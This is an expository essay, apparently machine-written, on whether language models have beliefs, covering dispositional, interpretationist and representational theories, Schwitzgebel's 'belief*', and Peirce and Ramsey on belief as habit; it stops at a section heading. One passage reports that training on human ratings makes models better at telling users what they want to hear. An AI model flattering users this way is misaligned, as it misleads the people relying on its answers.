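# Belief and knowledge in learned AI systems: dispositions or explicit representations

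## What belief means, and what training leaves in a network

In the philosophy of mind, belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. People routinely attribute beliefs to one another, mostly to explain or predict behavior. In a typical example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walked to the fridge because she wanted a beer and thought there was one inside. Users and engineers now talk the same way about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They say that a model "knows" who wrote a novel, or "thinks" that a line of code has a bug.

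Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it is ever literally true that an AI system believes or knows something. Language models are an unusual case because no programmer entered the facts they give back. Any beliefs they have came from training, which leaves behind a very long list of numbers. For a model to believe something, it may be enough that it tends to answer and act in certain ways, or some state inside it may have to stand for the fact in question.

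### Propositions, beliefs and credences

People believe propositions, which can be true or false and can be expressed by different sentences. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris ist die Hauptstadt Frankreichs" express the same proposition. Belief is one of several attitudes people can take to a proposition. One person may believe that it will rain, while another hopes so and a third doubts it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be and false otherwise, whereas a desire is merely unsatisfied if the world doesn't match it. Anything that counts as a belief, in a person or a machine, must therefore be capable of being wrong.

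Most beliefs are out of mind most of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then tells his daughter during a video on molluscs. During those days, Kai has a standing belief, which he holds without thinking about it. The belief becomes occurrent, or active in thought, when he recalls it to tell her.

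Beliefs also vary in strength, which philosophers measure with a credence, a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). They disagree about whether believing something outright is just having a high enough credence in it or is a different attitude.

### Three accounts of what makes someone a believer

Dispositionalists hold that to believe a proposition is to be disposed to act and react as though it were true, for example by assenting to it, relying on it in making plans, and showing surprise if it turns out false. On this view, it does not matter what produces these tendencies inside the believer. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* defends a version that also counts tendencies to have certain conscious experiences.

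Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, also start from behaviour, but as interpreted by an observer. The observer assumes that the subject is broadly rational, attributes beliefs and desires to it, and works out what it would do if it had them. The subject has those beliefs if this attribution captures its behaviour better than any rival.

Representationalists hold that a believer has an inner state that stands for the proposition and functions as a belief, for example by contributing to inferences and guiding action. Jerry Fodor, the most influential of them, took these states to be sentences in a "language of thought"; others think they are more like maps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind largely accept this view.

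All three are claims about the grounds of belief attributions, meaning the facts that make them true. Grounds can differ from evidence. A thermometer reading of 39°C is evidence that a patient has a fever, but the fever consists in the patient's high body temperature, which would be the same if nobody measured it. Similarly, everyone in this debate agrees that a person who packs an umbrella probably believes that it will rain. They disagree about whether believing this consists in being disposed to do such things, or whether the disposition is only an outward sign of the belief.

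If every creature with the right dispositions also had the right inner representation, and vice versa, no observation of behaviour or brain could separate the two theories. Their defenders would still disagree about whether the dispositions or the representation ground belief. Schwitzgebel explicitly holds that the surface facts must constitute belief, not merely vary with it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who comes to Earth and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, though nobody knows what is in his head. Even if someone later proved that only a creature with human-like representations could behave as Rudolfo does, a dispositionalist could still maintain that the representations matter only because they sustain his pattern of behaviour.

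### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units with connections between them, and every connection has a number attached, its weight. A unit multiplies each value that reaches it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. In symbols, with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the unit computes

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

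where b is one more adjustable number and f is some simple curve, for instance one that turns every negative sum into zero. The result, a, is the unit's activation. The activations of one layer serve as the inputs to the next, until the last layer delivers the output.

Before training, the weights are more or less random and so is the output. The training program feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the desired one, and computes an error measure that engineers call the loss, L. It then calculates, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

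new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here ∂L/∂w is that rate of change and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over millions or billions of examples, and nobody decides what a particular weight is for.

A language model's training examples are stretches of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The task is to predict the next token from the ones before it. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss on a single prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 after the first five words, the loss is 1.61. If later adjustments raise the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. Each step makes only a tiny difference, and the model uses the same weights for every other sentence, so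 an adjustment prompted by a sentence about France may also change its predictions about Germany.

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, then revises that list layer by layer, partly by drawing in information from earlier tokens. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model should give "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write a whole answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

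These probabilities attach to tokens, so they can't be read directly as credences, which are degrees of belief in propositions. Asked for the capital of France, a model might divide its probability between "Paris" and "The", because "The capital of France is Paris" is also a good answer. The split reflects two ways of starting the answer, not doubt about the capital. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report an argument by Keeling and Street that the gap between token probabilities and credences is very hard to bridge.

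### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers call this first and longest stage pretraining, and it often uses trillions of words. It produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. A base model may well follow the question about France with more quiz questions.

Further training turns the model into one that answers requests. Developers first train it on examples of requests paired with good responses. Then they have it produce several answers to the same request, ask people to rate them, and adjust the weights so that highly rated answers become more probable. At some point, a second model trained to predict the ratings usually replaces the human raters. In another stage, the most advanced models learn to write out their reasoning before the answer, often with a reward when the final answer passes an automatic check.

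Herrmann and Levinstein observe that training on human ratings makes models better at telling users what they want to hear, which makes their answers weaker evidence of what they believe. But raters also tend to mark down factual errors. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Mollo and Millière that this pressure selects inner states for their contribution to getting facts right, and so gives those states the function of representing the world as well as the text. The same model could easily show both effects, in different proportions on different subjects.

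Being trained to predict the next token does not seem to rule out having beliefs. Some critics think it does, because a language model only predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. It ignores the later stages of training, and it mistakes the task that shaped a system for a full account of how the system performs that task. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same reply by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, and tracking the truth was at most a means to that, yet humans do track it at least some of the time. Tracking the truth could also be a means to predicting text. Whether any given model does so is still an open question about that model, as Herrmann and Levinstein accept.

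### Weights and activations

After training, only the weights remain, stored in a file and fixed while people use the model. Activations are the values the network computes for a particular text, and they exist only during that run. Each conversation starts from the same weights, with no trace of earlier conversations. Chatbots that seem to remember a user generally do so by adding saved notes to the new text. Thousands of people can use the same weights at once, and each separate run is an instance of the model.

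This division closely resembles the one between standing and occurrent belief, with the weights as Kai's memory and the activations as the moment of recall. The parallel is useful, but it favours the view that beliefs are explicit representations, because it treats a standing belief as a stored item. A dispositionalist can describe an idle model without any such item. Salt in a packet is soluble even when none of it is dissolving, and a model that nobody is running may still be disposed to answer "Paris".

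### A model that answers "Paris"

Take, then, a language model that answers "Paris" when someone asks it for the capital of France. An investigator who wonders whether it believes this has four kinds of thing to look at:

- **Answers to rephrasings.** The investigator can ask in German, ask which country has Paris as its capital, or insist that the capital is really Nice, and see whether the answer holds.
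- **Use of the fact when nobody asks for it.** A traveller wants a week in France that avoids the capital. Does the itinerary leave Paris out?
- **Activations.** Researchers can record them all while the model processes a sentence about Paris. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read off from the activations alone whether the sentence is true.
- **The effect of altering weights.** An engineer can change some of them so that the model answers "Rome", then check whether its travel plans change to match.

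For a dispositionalist, the rephrasings and the itinerary settle whether the network has the belief, provided they cover a wide enough range of situations. One correct answer counts for little. Steady answers, sensible plans and resistance to bad suggestions show the pattern that believing consists in, rather than pointing to something further. Those who also require conscious experience would say that this settles only the behavioural part. Activations and weights help explain why the pattern holds but have no other bearing on whether the network has the belief.

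Interpretationists ask what best predicts the same behaviour. For them, the itinerary is better evidence of belief than the quiz answer. The description "produces 'Paris' after 'capital of France'" predicts the quiz answer but not the itinerary. Attributing a belief about the capital, together with the aim of giving the traveller what she asked for, predicts both. If a simpler description predicted all of the system's behaviour equally well, interpretationists would no longer have a reason to attribute the belief.

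A representationalist treats all these answers as evidence about an internal state that lies behind them. Millière and Buckner set two main conditions for representation, which are that the state must reliably carry the information and that the system must use that information to produce its behaviour. It would be decisive to find a particular state with the content that Paris is the capital, and to show that changing this state alone shifted the answers and the itinerary together. A successful probe would not be enough, because a network can carry information that it never uses. Showing that altered weights lead to altered answers also proves little, since all parties agree that the weights produce the behaviour.

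Dispositionalists and representationalists can disagree about whether the same machine has beliefs. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a huge database of possible conversations. A dispositionalist who counts only behaviour has to credit it with beliefs if its replies are good enough. A representationalist can refuse, because nothing in the machine stands for Paris and is reused across tasks. Millière and Buckner point out that real language models are not machines of this kind, because they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. So an objection to Block's machine does not automatically apply to them.

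Researchers' choice of method need not reflect a view about what belief consists in. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking for belief inside the model, as a representationalist would, but their reasons are mostly practical, and they grant that on many accounts belief requires no inner representation of truth. A person's bets reveal something about her credences because she wants the money, and a language model has no use for money. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought models' behaviour in 2024 was too limited to support much interpretation, whereas researchers can measure and alter a model's weights and activations exactly. The point about behaviour is weaker now, because developers connect models to tools and databases and let them pursue goals over many steps, which gives observers far more behaviour to interpret.

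*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) concludes that language models have robust internal representations, but leaves open whether they have robust dispositions to act, because the answers of models at the time could change with the wording of the prompt. A representationalist might find this result somewhat encouraging, but a dispositionalist would reply that a system does not yet have the belief if its answer depends on how one phrases the question.

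## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

The requirements of the dispositional theory determine how much a model's answers can vary before it stops counting as a believer. Philosophers usually describe a disposition with a conditional of the form "if condition C arises, the object will, or probably will, enter state S." On this theory, a belief is a large set of such dispositions, most of which are never triggered.

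### Stalnaker's definition and Schwitzgebel's

Robert Stalnaker (1984) defines belief and desire in terms of each other. Someone believes that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if P and her other beliefs were true. She desires that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if her beliefs were true. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes both definitions, along with a similar definition of belief by Ruth Barcan Marcus, on which a believer is disposed to act as if the believed state of affairs obtained.

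Suppose Asha wants to be in Lyon by noon and walks to platform 4, which would get her there if the Lyon train left from that platform. If the train actually leaves from platform 6, she will miss it, but she still counts as believing that it leaves from platform 4, because the test is how her actions would turn out if the belief were true. The definition therefore allows for false beliefs without mentioning anything in her head. The link Stalnaker draws between belief and readiness to act goes back to the pragmatism of Charles Peirce and Frank Ramsey.

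*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) starts from stereotypes, the clusters of properties people associate with a kind of thing. Tigers are stereotypically striped and four-legged, but a tiger with three legs is still a tiger. Some stereotypes consist entirely of dispositions. A hot-tempered person flares up at small provocations and takes a long time to cool down, and being hot-tempered is just fitting that description well enough. Schwitzgebel thinks belief works the same way. To believe that P is to match, closely enough and in the right respects, the dispositional stereotype for believing that P.

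His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. The stereotype includes behavioural dispositions, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer or offering one to a thirsty guest. It also includes cognitive dispositions, such as concluding that there is beer in the house, and phenomenal dispositions, which are tendencies to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise if the fridge turns out to be empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, but the more of them a person has, and the more central they are, the more appropriate it is to say that she has the belief.

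People can also fail to show a disposition without losing the belief. Joe may know that there is beer in his fridge but deny it to a thirsty guest because he is stingy, or keep quiet because speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel counts these as excused deviations. He offers no strict rule for telling excused from unexcused cases, but a good sign that a deviation is excused is that it stays within narrow limits. For example, once the guest leaves, Joe goes back to acting as if he has beer.

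Something similar should hold for language models. If a user asks a model to play a medieval monk and it then denies that America exists, the denial is excused because it stops when the role-play ends. There is no such excuse when a model changes its answer because the user reordered the words of the question.

### With or without experience

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide dispositional theories of belief according to whether they include phenomenal dispositions, such as the disposition to feel surprised. Stalnaker and Marcus hold versions of narrow dispositionalism, which leaves them out, while Schwitzgebel holds wide dispositionalism, which includes them. The distinction rarely makes a difference for a person, since people who act as if there were beer in the fridge normally also feel surprised when there isn't. But it may determine whether a machine has beliefs.

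On the narrow theory, a machine can have beliefs because of how it behaves, whether or not it feels anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to language agents, programs that surround a language model with files for its observations, goals and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants all run on a language model. One inhabitant had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the others, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every viable narrow theory implies that such agents have beliefs and desires. They add that on Stalnaker's or Marcus's theory, even a simple program trained by rewards could have beliefs and desires if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that served its goals.

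A bare chatbot is a harder case than an agent. Stalnaker's definition needs desires for the actions to satisfy, and it isn't obvious that a model that hasn't been given a task has any. A model asked to plan a trip at least behaves as if it had a goal. It also matters whether producing text counts as acting. Schwitzgebel points out that if belief requires dispositions to move about in a shared world, a robot might have beliefs but a text-only model never could.

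On the wide theory, a machine without experiences lacks a whole class of the relevant dispositions, so it can be at best a borderline believer, however well it behaves. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that anyone has given a good reason for including experience among these dispositions. They argue that if aliens arrived, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious.

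Schwitzgebel answers that we care about what people inwardly think as well as what they do. If a friend always called plaid dungarees hideous but secretly felt delight whenever she saw them, we would hesitate to say that she believed they were hideous. This is a fair point about experiences that contradict behaviour, but a machine without experiences has none that could contradict its behaviour. Schwitzgebel accepts that people's intuitions probably diverge about beings with no inner life, and says he has no strong objection to a purely behavioural version of the account defended on practical grounds.

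### In-between cases

A person can match the stereotype for a belief only in part. Schwitzgebel's Ellen learned Spanish at school and readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly uses words like *anarquista* as masculine when she is talking about a man. We can say she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but it is better to say she doesn't if we want to know whether she will make mistakes when speaking Spanish.

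Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it over lunch with a friend, but she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in a certain mood she would admit it to her therapist. Schwitzgebel says that while she is at work and not thinking about him, she is in between believing and not believing that he smokes. On his view, once we have fully described how she is disposed to act, think and feel, there need be no further fact about what she "really" believes.

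Geraldine is confident of one answer about whether her son smokes when she is at lunch and of the opposite answer at two in the morning, and she has both tendencies all the time. A credence of, say, 0.6 that he smokes would be the wrong description of her, because a person with that credence is unsure, as one might be about an election.

Schwitzgebel notes that some mixtures of dispositions are familiar enough to puzzle hardly anyone. Many people can recognize an old classmate's surname but can't recall it unprompted. A model that agrees that cobalt is element 27 but cannot name element 27 would fit the same pattern. But we can't assume that models in general follow human patterns. The stereotypes are useful when applied to people because someone who fits one part usually fits the rest. If a model's quiz answers predicted little about the travel plans it makes, the stereotype would be a poor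 guide to that model even where its quiz answers were perfect.

### GPT-4 on cobalt and Paris

Schwitzgebel's blog post *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* (November 2023) applies this approach to two short conversations with GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models. In one, he asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Manganese is number 25, so the answer is cobalt, number 27. GPT-4 first gave iron, number 26, and then switched without explanation to technetium, number 43, which is directly below manganese.

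The other conversation was about the capital of France. When Schwitzgebel suggested that it was Nice, GPT-4 contradicted him. It also applied the correct answer to a different question, proposing places outside Paris when he asked about sights for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital.

Schwitzgebel did not conclude that GPT-4 believed that Paris is the capital, since he presumed that it had no experiences. Instead he proposed a new term, belief*, for belief without any commitment to consciousness. Roughly, and with a stability condition that he added in his later paper, a language model believes* that P if:

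- it consistently outputs P, or something to the same effect, when someone asks directly;
- it often does so when P bears on something else it is writing;
- it rarely outputs denials of P or claims of ignorance about it;
- where P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to the text, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes it likely to;
- these tendencies are fairly stable unless new evidence against P comes up.

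By this standard, GPT-4 did not believe* anything about the element two places from manganese, but perhaps it did believe* that Paris is the capital of France. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel put the manganese question to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It first answered iron, then listed the three atomic numbers correctly and ended with cobalt. Much stronger models have since replaced both, but these answers still show that one model can have a robust pattern of dispositions on one topic and hardly any on another. The question "do language models have beliefs?" is therefore too coarse.

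One transcript is weak evidence of a disposition, because the program that runs a model usually picks each token partly at random. Suppose an investigator asked a model the question a hundred times in fresh conversations and got "cobalt" sixty times and "iron" forty times, always without a sign of doubt. An accurate description would give both counts and whatever tips the model toward one answer or the other, rather than a credence of 0.6, because the model would be more like Geraldine than like someone unsure about an election.

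Schwitzgebel expects the asterisk to disappear in practice. If a nursing robot goes to the drawer where it left the pills yesterday, but somebody has since moved them, people will naturally say that the robot thinks the pills are there, and they won't want to pronounce an asterisk every time. The meaning of "belief" may simply shift. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without a new word. It argues that everyday practice gives us a reason, which further evidence could defeat, to credit language models with undemanding states such as beliefs, but that we should be more cautious about crediting them with consciousness.

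### Is this antirealism?

If belief is whatever pattern people find it useful to pick out, it is unclear whether beliefs really exist. Krzysztof Posłajko's book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) defends minimal non-realism, the view that belief attributions can be true and useful, but beliefs are neither a natural kind nor inner causes of behaviour. He argues that ordinary people assume beliefs are such causes, and so are partly mistaken about belief.

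Schwitzgebel replied that he sees less of a mistake. In his view, everyday thinking about belief mixes strands that treat beliefs as stored inner causes with others that concern only the visible pattern. A dispositional theory is one acceptable way to make this thinking consistent, and under that theory beliefs are real enough. Saying that someone went to the fridge "because" she believed there was beer in it doesn't prove that beliefs are inner causes, since a glass can also break because it was fragile.

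Posłajko, in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, concedes that "because" can have a non-causal reading but thinks the causal one is simpler. He compares beliefs to heads of state. Heads of state clearly exist, and the term is useful, but some are figureheads and others near-dictators, and little of interest is true of all of them. In the commentary *Dispositionalism and Realism* (2025), Bantegnie objects that Posłajko's definition of realism begs the question against dispositionalists. Posłajko partly accepts this. He would call the resulting view realist if general laws held the dispositions together and the dispositions had a common internal basis, but he sees little evidence of such laws.

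That makes the dispute partly empirical, and the answer could differ between people and machines. The two philosophers differ more sharply over which machines qualify as believers. Posłajko describes a robot that is "basically a mix of a chatbot and a Roomba". It answers questions, defends some of its answers and steers itself towards goals that others have set. He thinks Schwitzgebel would have to count it as a believer if its answers were consistent enough. Posłajko himself would require a richer set of dispositions, including independent motivations and plans. He adds that since the concept of belief has no hidden essence, we should also ask whether extending it to robots would serve our social and moral aims.

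Any dispositionalist can adopt this higher bar, but they need to defend it. It is easy to see why a believer must be able to use the belief for some purpose, but less clear why that purpose must be the believer's own. An employee who cares nothing for the firm's goals still believes that the meeting is at three.

### One belief, opposite behaviour

Roderick Chisholm objected in 1957 that no belief produces a particular behaviour by itself. If Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the station in twenty-five minutes, he is disposed to go there only if he wants to meet her and has roughly correct beliefs about the way. Posłajko borrows another example from Crispin Wright, in which someone who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to bathe, or may happily plunge in because she likes cold water. A definition of one belief in terms of behaviour therefore has to mention desires and other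 beliefs, which seems to make it circular.

Stalnaker's reply is already in his definition, which mentions desires openly and defines belief and desire together. What behaviour has to fit is the whole set. There is a standard technique for doing this without a vicious circle, the Ramsey sentence. One writes down everything that connects beliefs and desires with each other and with behaviour, as a single long statement T(b, d). Then one replaces the mental terms with variables and claims only that something plays these parts:

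∃x ∃y T(x, y)

In Asha's case, a tiny fragment would be that she has some states x and y such that x and y together make her walk to platform 4, while x without y leaves her sitting in the café. The words "belief" and "desire" no longer occur. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues that behaviourists can use this technique if they let the variables stand for the causal bases of dispositions, meaning whatever inside a thing gives it the disposition. But the definition then commits them to inner causes of some kind, though it leaves open what these are like.

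Schwitzgebel accepts Chisholm's point. He only wants to say when a particular person has a particular belief, and he can mention her other attitudes in doing so. The circularity is a problem for someone who wants to replace all talk of minds with talk of behaviour.

The objection causes less trouble for a language model than one might expect, because an investigator can set the goal in the prompt. She can ask for an itinerary for a week in France that avoids the capital, then for one that includes it. If the model believes* that Paris is the capital, the first itinerary should leave out Paris and the second should include it. The same belief then shows in opposite behaviour, as in the cold sea example. This doesn't settle what, if anything, the model itself wants, and Stalnaker's definition still applies only if the goal in the prompt counts as a desire.

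### The lookup table

Ned Block's machine is a more serious problem for the narrow theory. It would pass every test with Paris just by looking up each reply in a stored list of possible conversations. Nobody could build it, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of just 100 tokens, and the observable universe has something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. But a theory of what belief consists in should be right about imaginary machines too.

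A wide dispositionalist can easily reply that the table presumably has no experiences, so it lacks the phenomenal dispositions and is at most an in-between case. That reply only works for those who would say the same about every machine without experience, however sophisticated its internal workings.

Someone who counts only behaviour has to accept the result. Schwitzgebel grants that such theories have an even stranger one. An entity made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted exactly like someone who believes this. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), he tries to make this kind of verdict easier to accept. He imagines aliens from Beta Hydri who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, list molybdenum at a higher price and plan their journeys around getting more of it. It seems natural to say that they value molybdenum over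 gold, and he suggests we should go on saying so even if they turn out to be solid balsa wood.

Schwitzgebel's alien case gives less support than it seems to for attributing beliefs to a lookup table. He stipulates that the aliens have conscious experiences, including a pleasant swelling in the shoulders when a trade succeeds, and these experiences may be why it feels right to say the aliens have beliefs. In his companion case, a brain scanner finds in Andi's head a sentence that means that giraffes are born six feet tall. Yet she would guess three feet if asked, and she would be astonished if a zookeeper told her the truth. It is hard to say that Andi believes the sentence in her head, so an inner sentence is not enough for belief without the dispositions. But this case doesn't settle Block's question either, which was whether the dispositions are enough without anything suitable inside.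 One could consistently hold that belief requires both.

Narrow dispositionalists can reasonably say that intuitions about a machine larger than the universe shouldn't count for much. But they still have to give up something many people find obvious, which makes their theory less attractive.

### Whether a disposition can explain anything

One objection to the dispositional view is that beliefs are supposed to explain behaviour. If Sydney's belief that there is beer in the fridge just is her disposition to go there when she wants one, then explaining her trip by her belief seems to amount to saying that she went because she was disposed to go. Molière mocked a doctor who gave this kind of explanation, saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to put people to sleep. According to the objection, the belief must instead be something that underlies the disposition and explains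 it.

The comparison is unfair because a belief is not a single disposition. Sydney's belief about the beer also covers what she will tell a guest and what she will conclude about the shopping, so citing it connects her walk to the fridge with many other things she would do. Even simple dispositions can be informative. If a glass breaks at a light tap, saying it was fragile attributes the break to the glass rather than to an unusually hard blow. Owens (2014) argues that attributions of mental states give causal explanations in this way. In his view, they describe a person's dispositions as a whole and don't have to pick out an inner state for each belief.

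The causes lie in the disposition's basis. A glass breaks when struck because of how its atoms are bonded, and salt dissolves because of its crystal structure. A dispositionalist can agree that something in Sydney's brain, or in a model's weights, produces the behaviour. But she denies that this basis must contain a separate item with the content that there is beer in the fridge, like a sentence on a slip of paper. No part of the glass means "breaks when struck". Likewise, a model's steady answers about Paris might depend on millions of weights that it also uses for Germany and for French grammar. Even so, "it answered 'Paris' because it believes* that Paris is the capital" could be a good explanation.

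Representationalists have to say exactly which representation caused an action, which is harder than it first appears. When Sydney got up, the cause could have been a stored "there is beer in the fridge", "there is beer in the fridge door", or "there is beer in the usual place". Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, calls this the Problem of Causal Specification and takes it as a sign that the theory commits representationalists to too much about how minds work inside.

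They can also ask in return why all these dispositions come and go together. When Sydney learns that her flatmate drank the last bottle, she at once stops going to the fridge, stops offering beer to guests and adds it to the shopping list. A single inner state that feeds into all of these behaviours would neatly explain why they change together. For this sort of reason, philosophers such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that a scientific theory of belief should describe the machinery underlying the dispositions. A complex basis could produce the same coordination, but a dispositionalist who says so needs to explain how.

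In a 2016 blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, Schwitzgebel wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism that day if science ever found the one structure people have when they believe that their daughter is at school. In his recent paper, he treats such a discovery as irrelevant. He argues that even if extraversion turned out to have a single basis in the human brain, an alien with a different brain and the same sociable habits would be just as extraverted, and that the same is true of belief.

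## Belief as habit: the pragmatist account and its test in learned systems

David Hume thought of belief as a kind of feeling, the special vividness that some ideas have in the mind. In 1859 the Scottish psychologist Alexander Bain proposed looking at action instead, and claimed that belief has no meaning apart from what we do. The American pragmatists and later the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey adopted his idea, as Engel recounts in *Belief as a Disposition to Act* (2005).

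Like dispositionalists, pragmatists care about what a believer would do, but they say more about where these tendencies come from. They think a belief is a habit, usually built up through experience, that lasts as long as it works. A neural network also gets its tendencies through many corrections, so the account seems to fit it well. But many habits aren't beliefs, so pragmatists have to say which habits qualify.

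### Bain and Peirce

Charles Peirce encountered Bain's definition of belief, "that upon which a man is prepared to act", in discussions at the Metaphysical Club. He later described pragmatism as little more than a corollary of it. In 1878 he wrote that the essence of belief is the establishment of a habit. Such a habit is mostly unconscious and lasts for some time, until a surprise disrupts it. He considered doubt the lack of a habit.

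A woman cycles to work over the same bridge every day. She doesn't think about the bridge, but she believes that it is open, because she is ready to ride over it. One morning she finds a barrier. She hesitates, asks a passer-by and looks at a map, and within a week she is riding another route without thinking about it. Peirce called the period between the two habits inquiry. Indoctrination or drugs might also end her hesitation, but he held that only evidence can properly settle belief.

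Peirce knew that most habits are not beliefs, so he said that beliefs are habits that are active in the imagination. A man who always puts his left leg into his trousers first probably doesn't picture doing so when he imagines getting dressed. But if he believes that fire is dangerous and imagines one breaking out beside him, he also imagines jumping back. And if he works out in imagination what he ought to do in a fire, that will affect what he does in a real one. Peirce also said that acting on a belief brings the results one wants only if the belief is true.

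### Ramsey's chicken

Ramsey used this tie to truth to say what a belief is about. His example, from 1927, is a chicken that has had unpleasant experiences with a certain kind of caterpillar and now leaves such caterpillars alone. He was willing to say that the chicken believes they are poisonous, and meant by this only that it avoids them because of those experiences. Engel sets out the chicken's options as follows:

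| | Caterpillar is poisonous | Caterpillar is edible |
|---|---|---|
| Eat it | upset stomach | good dinner |
| Leave it | no upset stomach | missed dinner |

Ramsey suggested that a set of actions counts as a belief that p when those actions are useful if and only if p is true. A chicken that leaves a caterpillar alone avoids being poisoned if the caterpillar is poisonous and misses a meal if it isn't, so on this account its behavior counts as a belief that the caterpillar is poisonous. The belief is true if acting on it is useful, in this case if the caterpillar is poisonous.

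Ramsey used usefulness to explain why the chicken's habit is about poison in the first place. He didn't use it to define truth, since he thought that "it is true that the caterpillar is poisonous" means no more than "the caterpillar is poisonous". His view can be confused with the doctrine that truth is whatever is useful, which critics attributed to the pragmatist William James, though James denied holding it.

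Whether an action is useful depends on what the agent wants. Someone who leaves her umbrella at home has made a mistake if it rains and she wants to stay dry, but not if she wants to dance in the rain. Defenders of Ramsey therefore look for the condition under which actions based on a belief would succeed whatever the agent wanted. Engel thinks this approach works mainly for general and lasting beliefs. It also works only for full belief, not for the partial beliefs that Ramsey measured by bets.

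A worse difficulty is that success also depends on the agent's other beliefs. Suppose Asha correctly believes that the Lyon train leaves from platform 4, but thinks it leaves at 9:10 instead of 9:00. She acts on a true belief about the platform and still misses the train. Mistakes can also cancel out. If she wrongly thinks the train leaves from platform 6 and misreads the station plan, she may end up at platform 4 and get to Lyon.

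The obvious repair is to say that a true belief guarantees success if the other beliefs behind the action are also true. But this explains the truth of one belief by the truth of others, so we can't work out what each belief is about separately. We could still work out what all of an agent's beliefs are about together, much as Stalnaker defines belief and desire together. That may be right for people, but it loses what made the chicken example attractive, which was that a single habit seemed enough to determine what a belief is about.

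Even the chicken's habit has no very definite content. Avoiding the caterpillar is equally useful whether the caterpillar is poisonous to every animal, poisonous only to chickens, or harmless in itself but full of parasites.

### Stricter and looser versions

Ramsey's friend Richard Braithwaite held in 1932 that to believe that p is to be disposed to act as if p were true. This is too strict because, as Chisholm objected, it leaves out desires and other beliefs. It is also too lax, since an actor who runs from a stage fire acts as if there were a fire. Engel contrasts it with a looser version, close to what philosophers now call functionalism, in which a belief helps to cause actions but also arises from other mental states, leads to others and takes part in inferences. A belief that someone keeps secret all her life can then still count, because it affects what else she thinks.

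The actor remains a problem. Engel sees it as part of a larger one, which is that belief, unlike a mere tendency, aims at truth. He contrasts people who change their minds by looking into a question with people changed by hypnosis or drill, who acquire new tendencies without ever considering what is true.

A language model's pretraining looks much more like drill than inquiry. Nobody gives the model reasons for thinking that Paris is the capital of France. Something closer to inquiry can happen later, when a model retrieves documents that contradict its first answer and corrects it. But this doesn't change the weights, so the old habit remains.

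Morelli (2025), in *Habits and Dispositions in Frank Ramsey’s Philosophy*, argues that Ramsey distinguished habits from dispositions, though commentators often treat them as the same thing. Ramsey's habits are rules or methods of thought. They include instincts, so he used the word more broadly than people who mean only acquired dispositions. One of his examples is the habit of going from the opinion that a toadstool is yellow to the opinion that it is unwholesome. The belief that a particular toadstool is unwholesome is a disposition produced by that habit. Ramsey thought we can criticise opinions only by criticising the habits behind them, and that a good habit is one that mostly leads to true opinions.

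The same distinction is useful for a trained network. Suppose a model says that a certain yellow toadstool isn't safe to eat. It may have learned something about that species, or it may give the same warning after any mention of wild mushrooms. If it always warns, a thousand correct warnings would be evidence that it follows this one rule, but hardly any evidence that it has a separate belief about each species.

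### Saying and living

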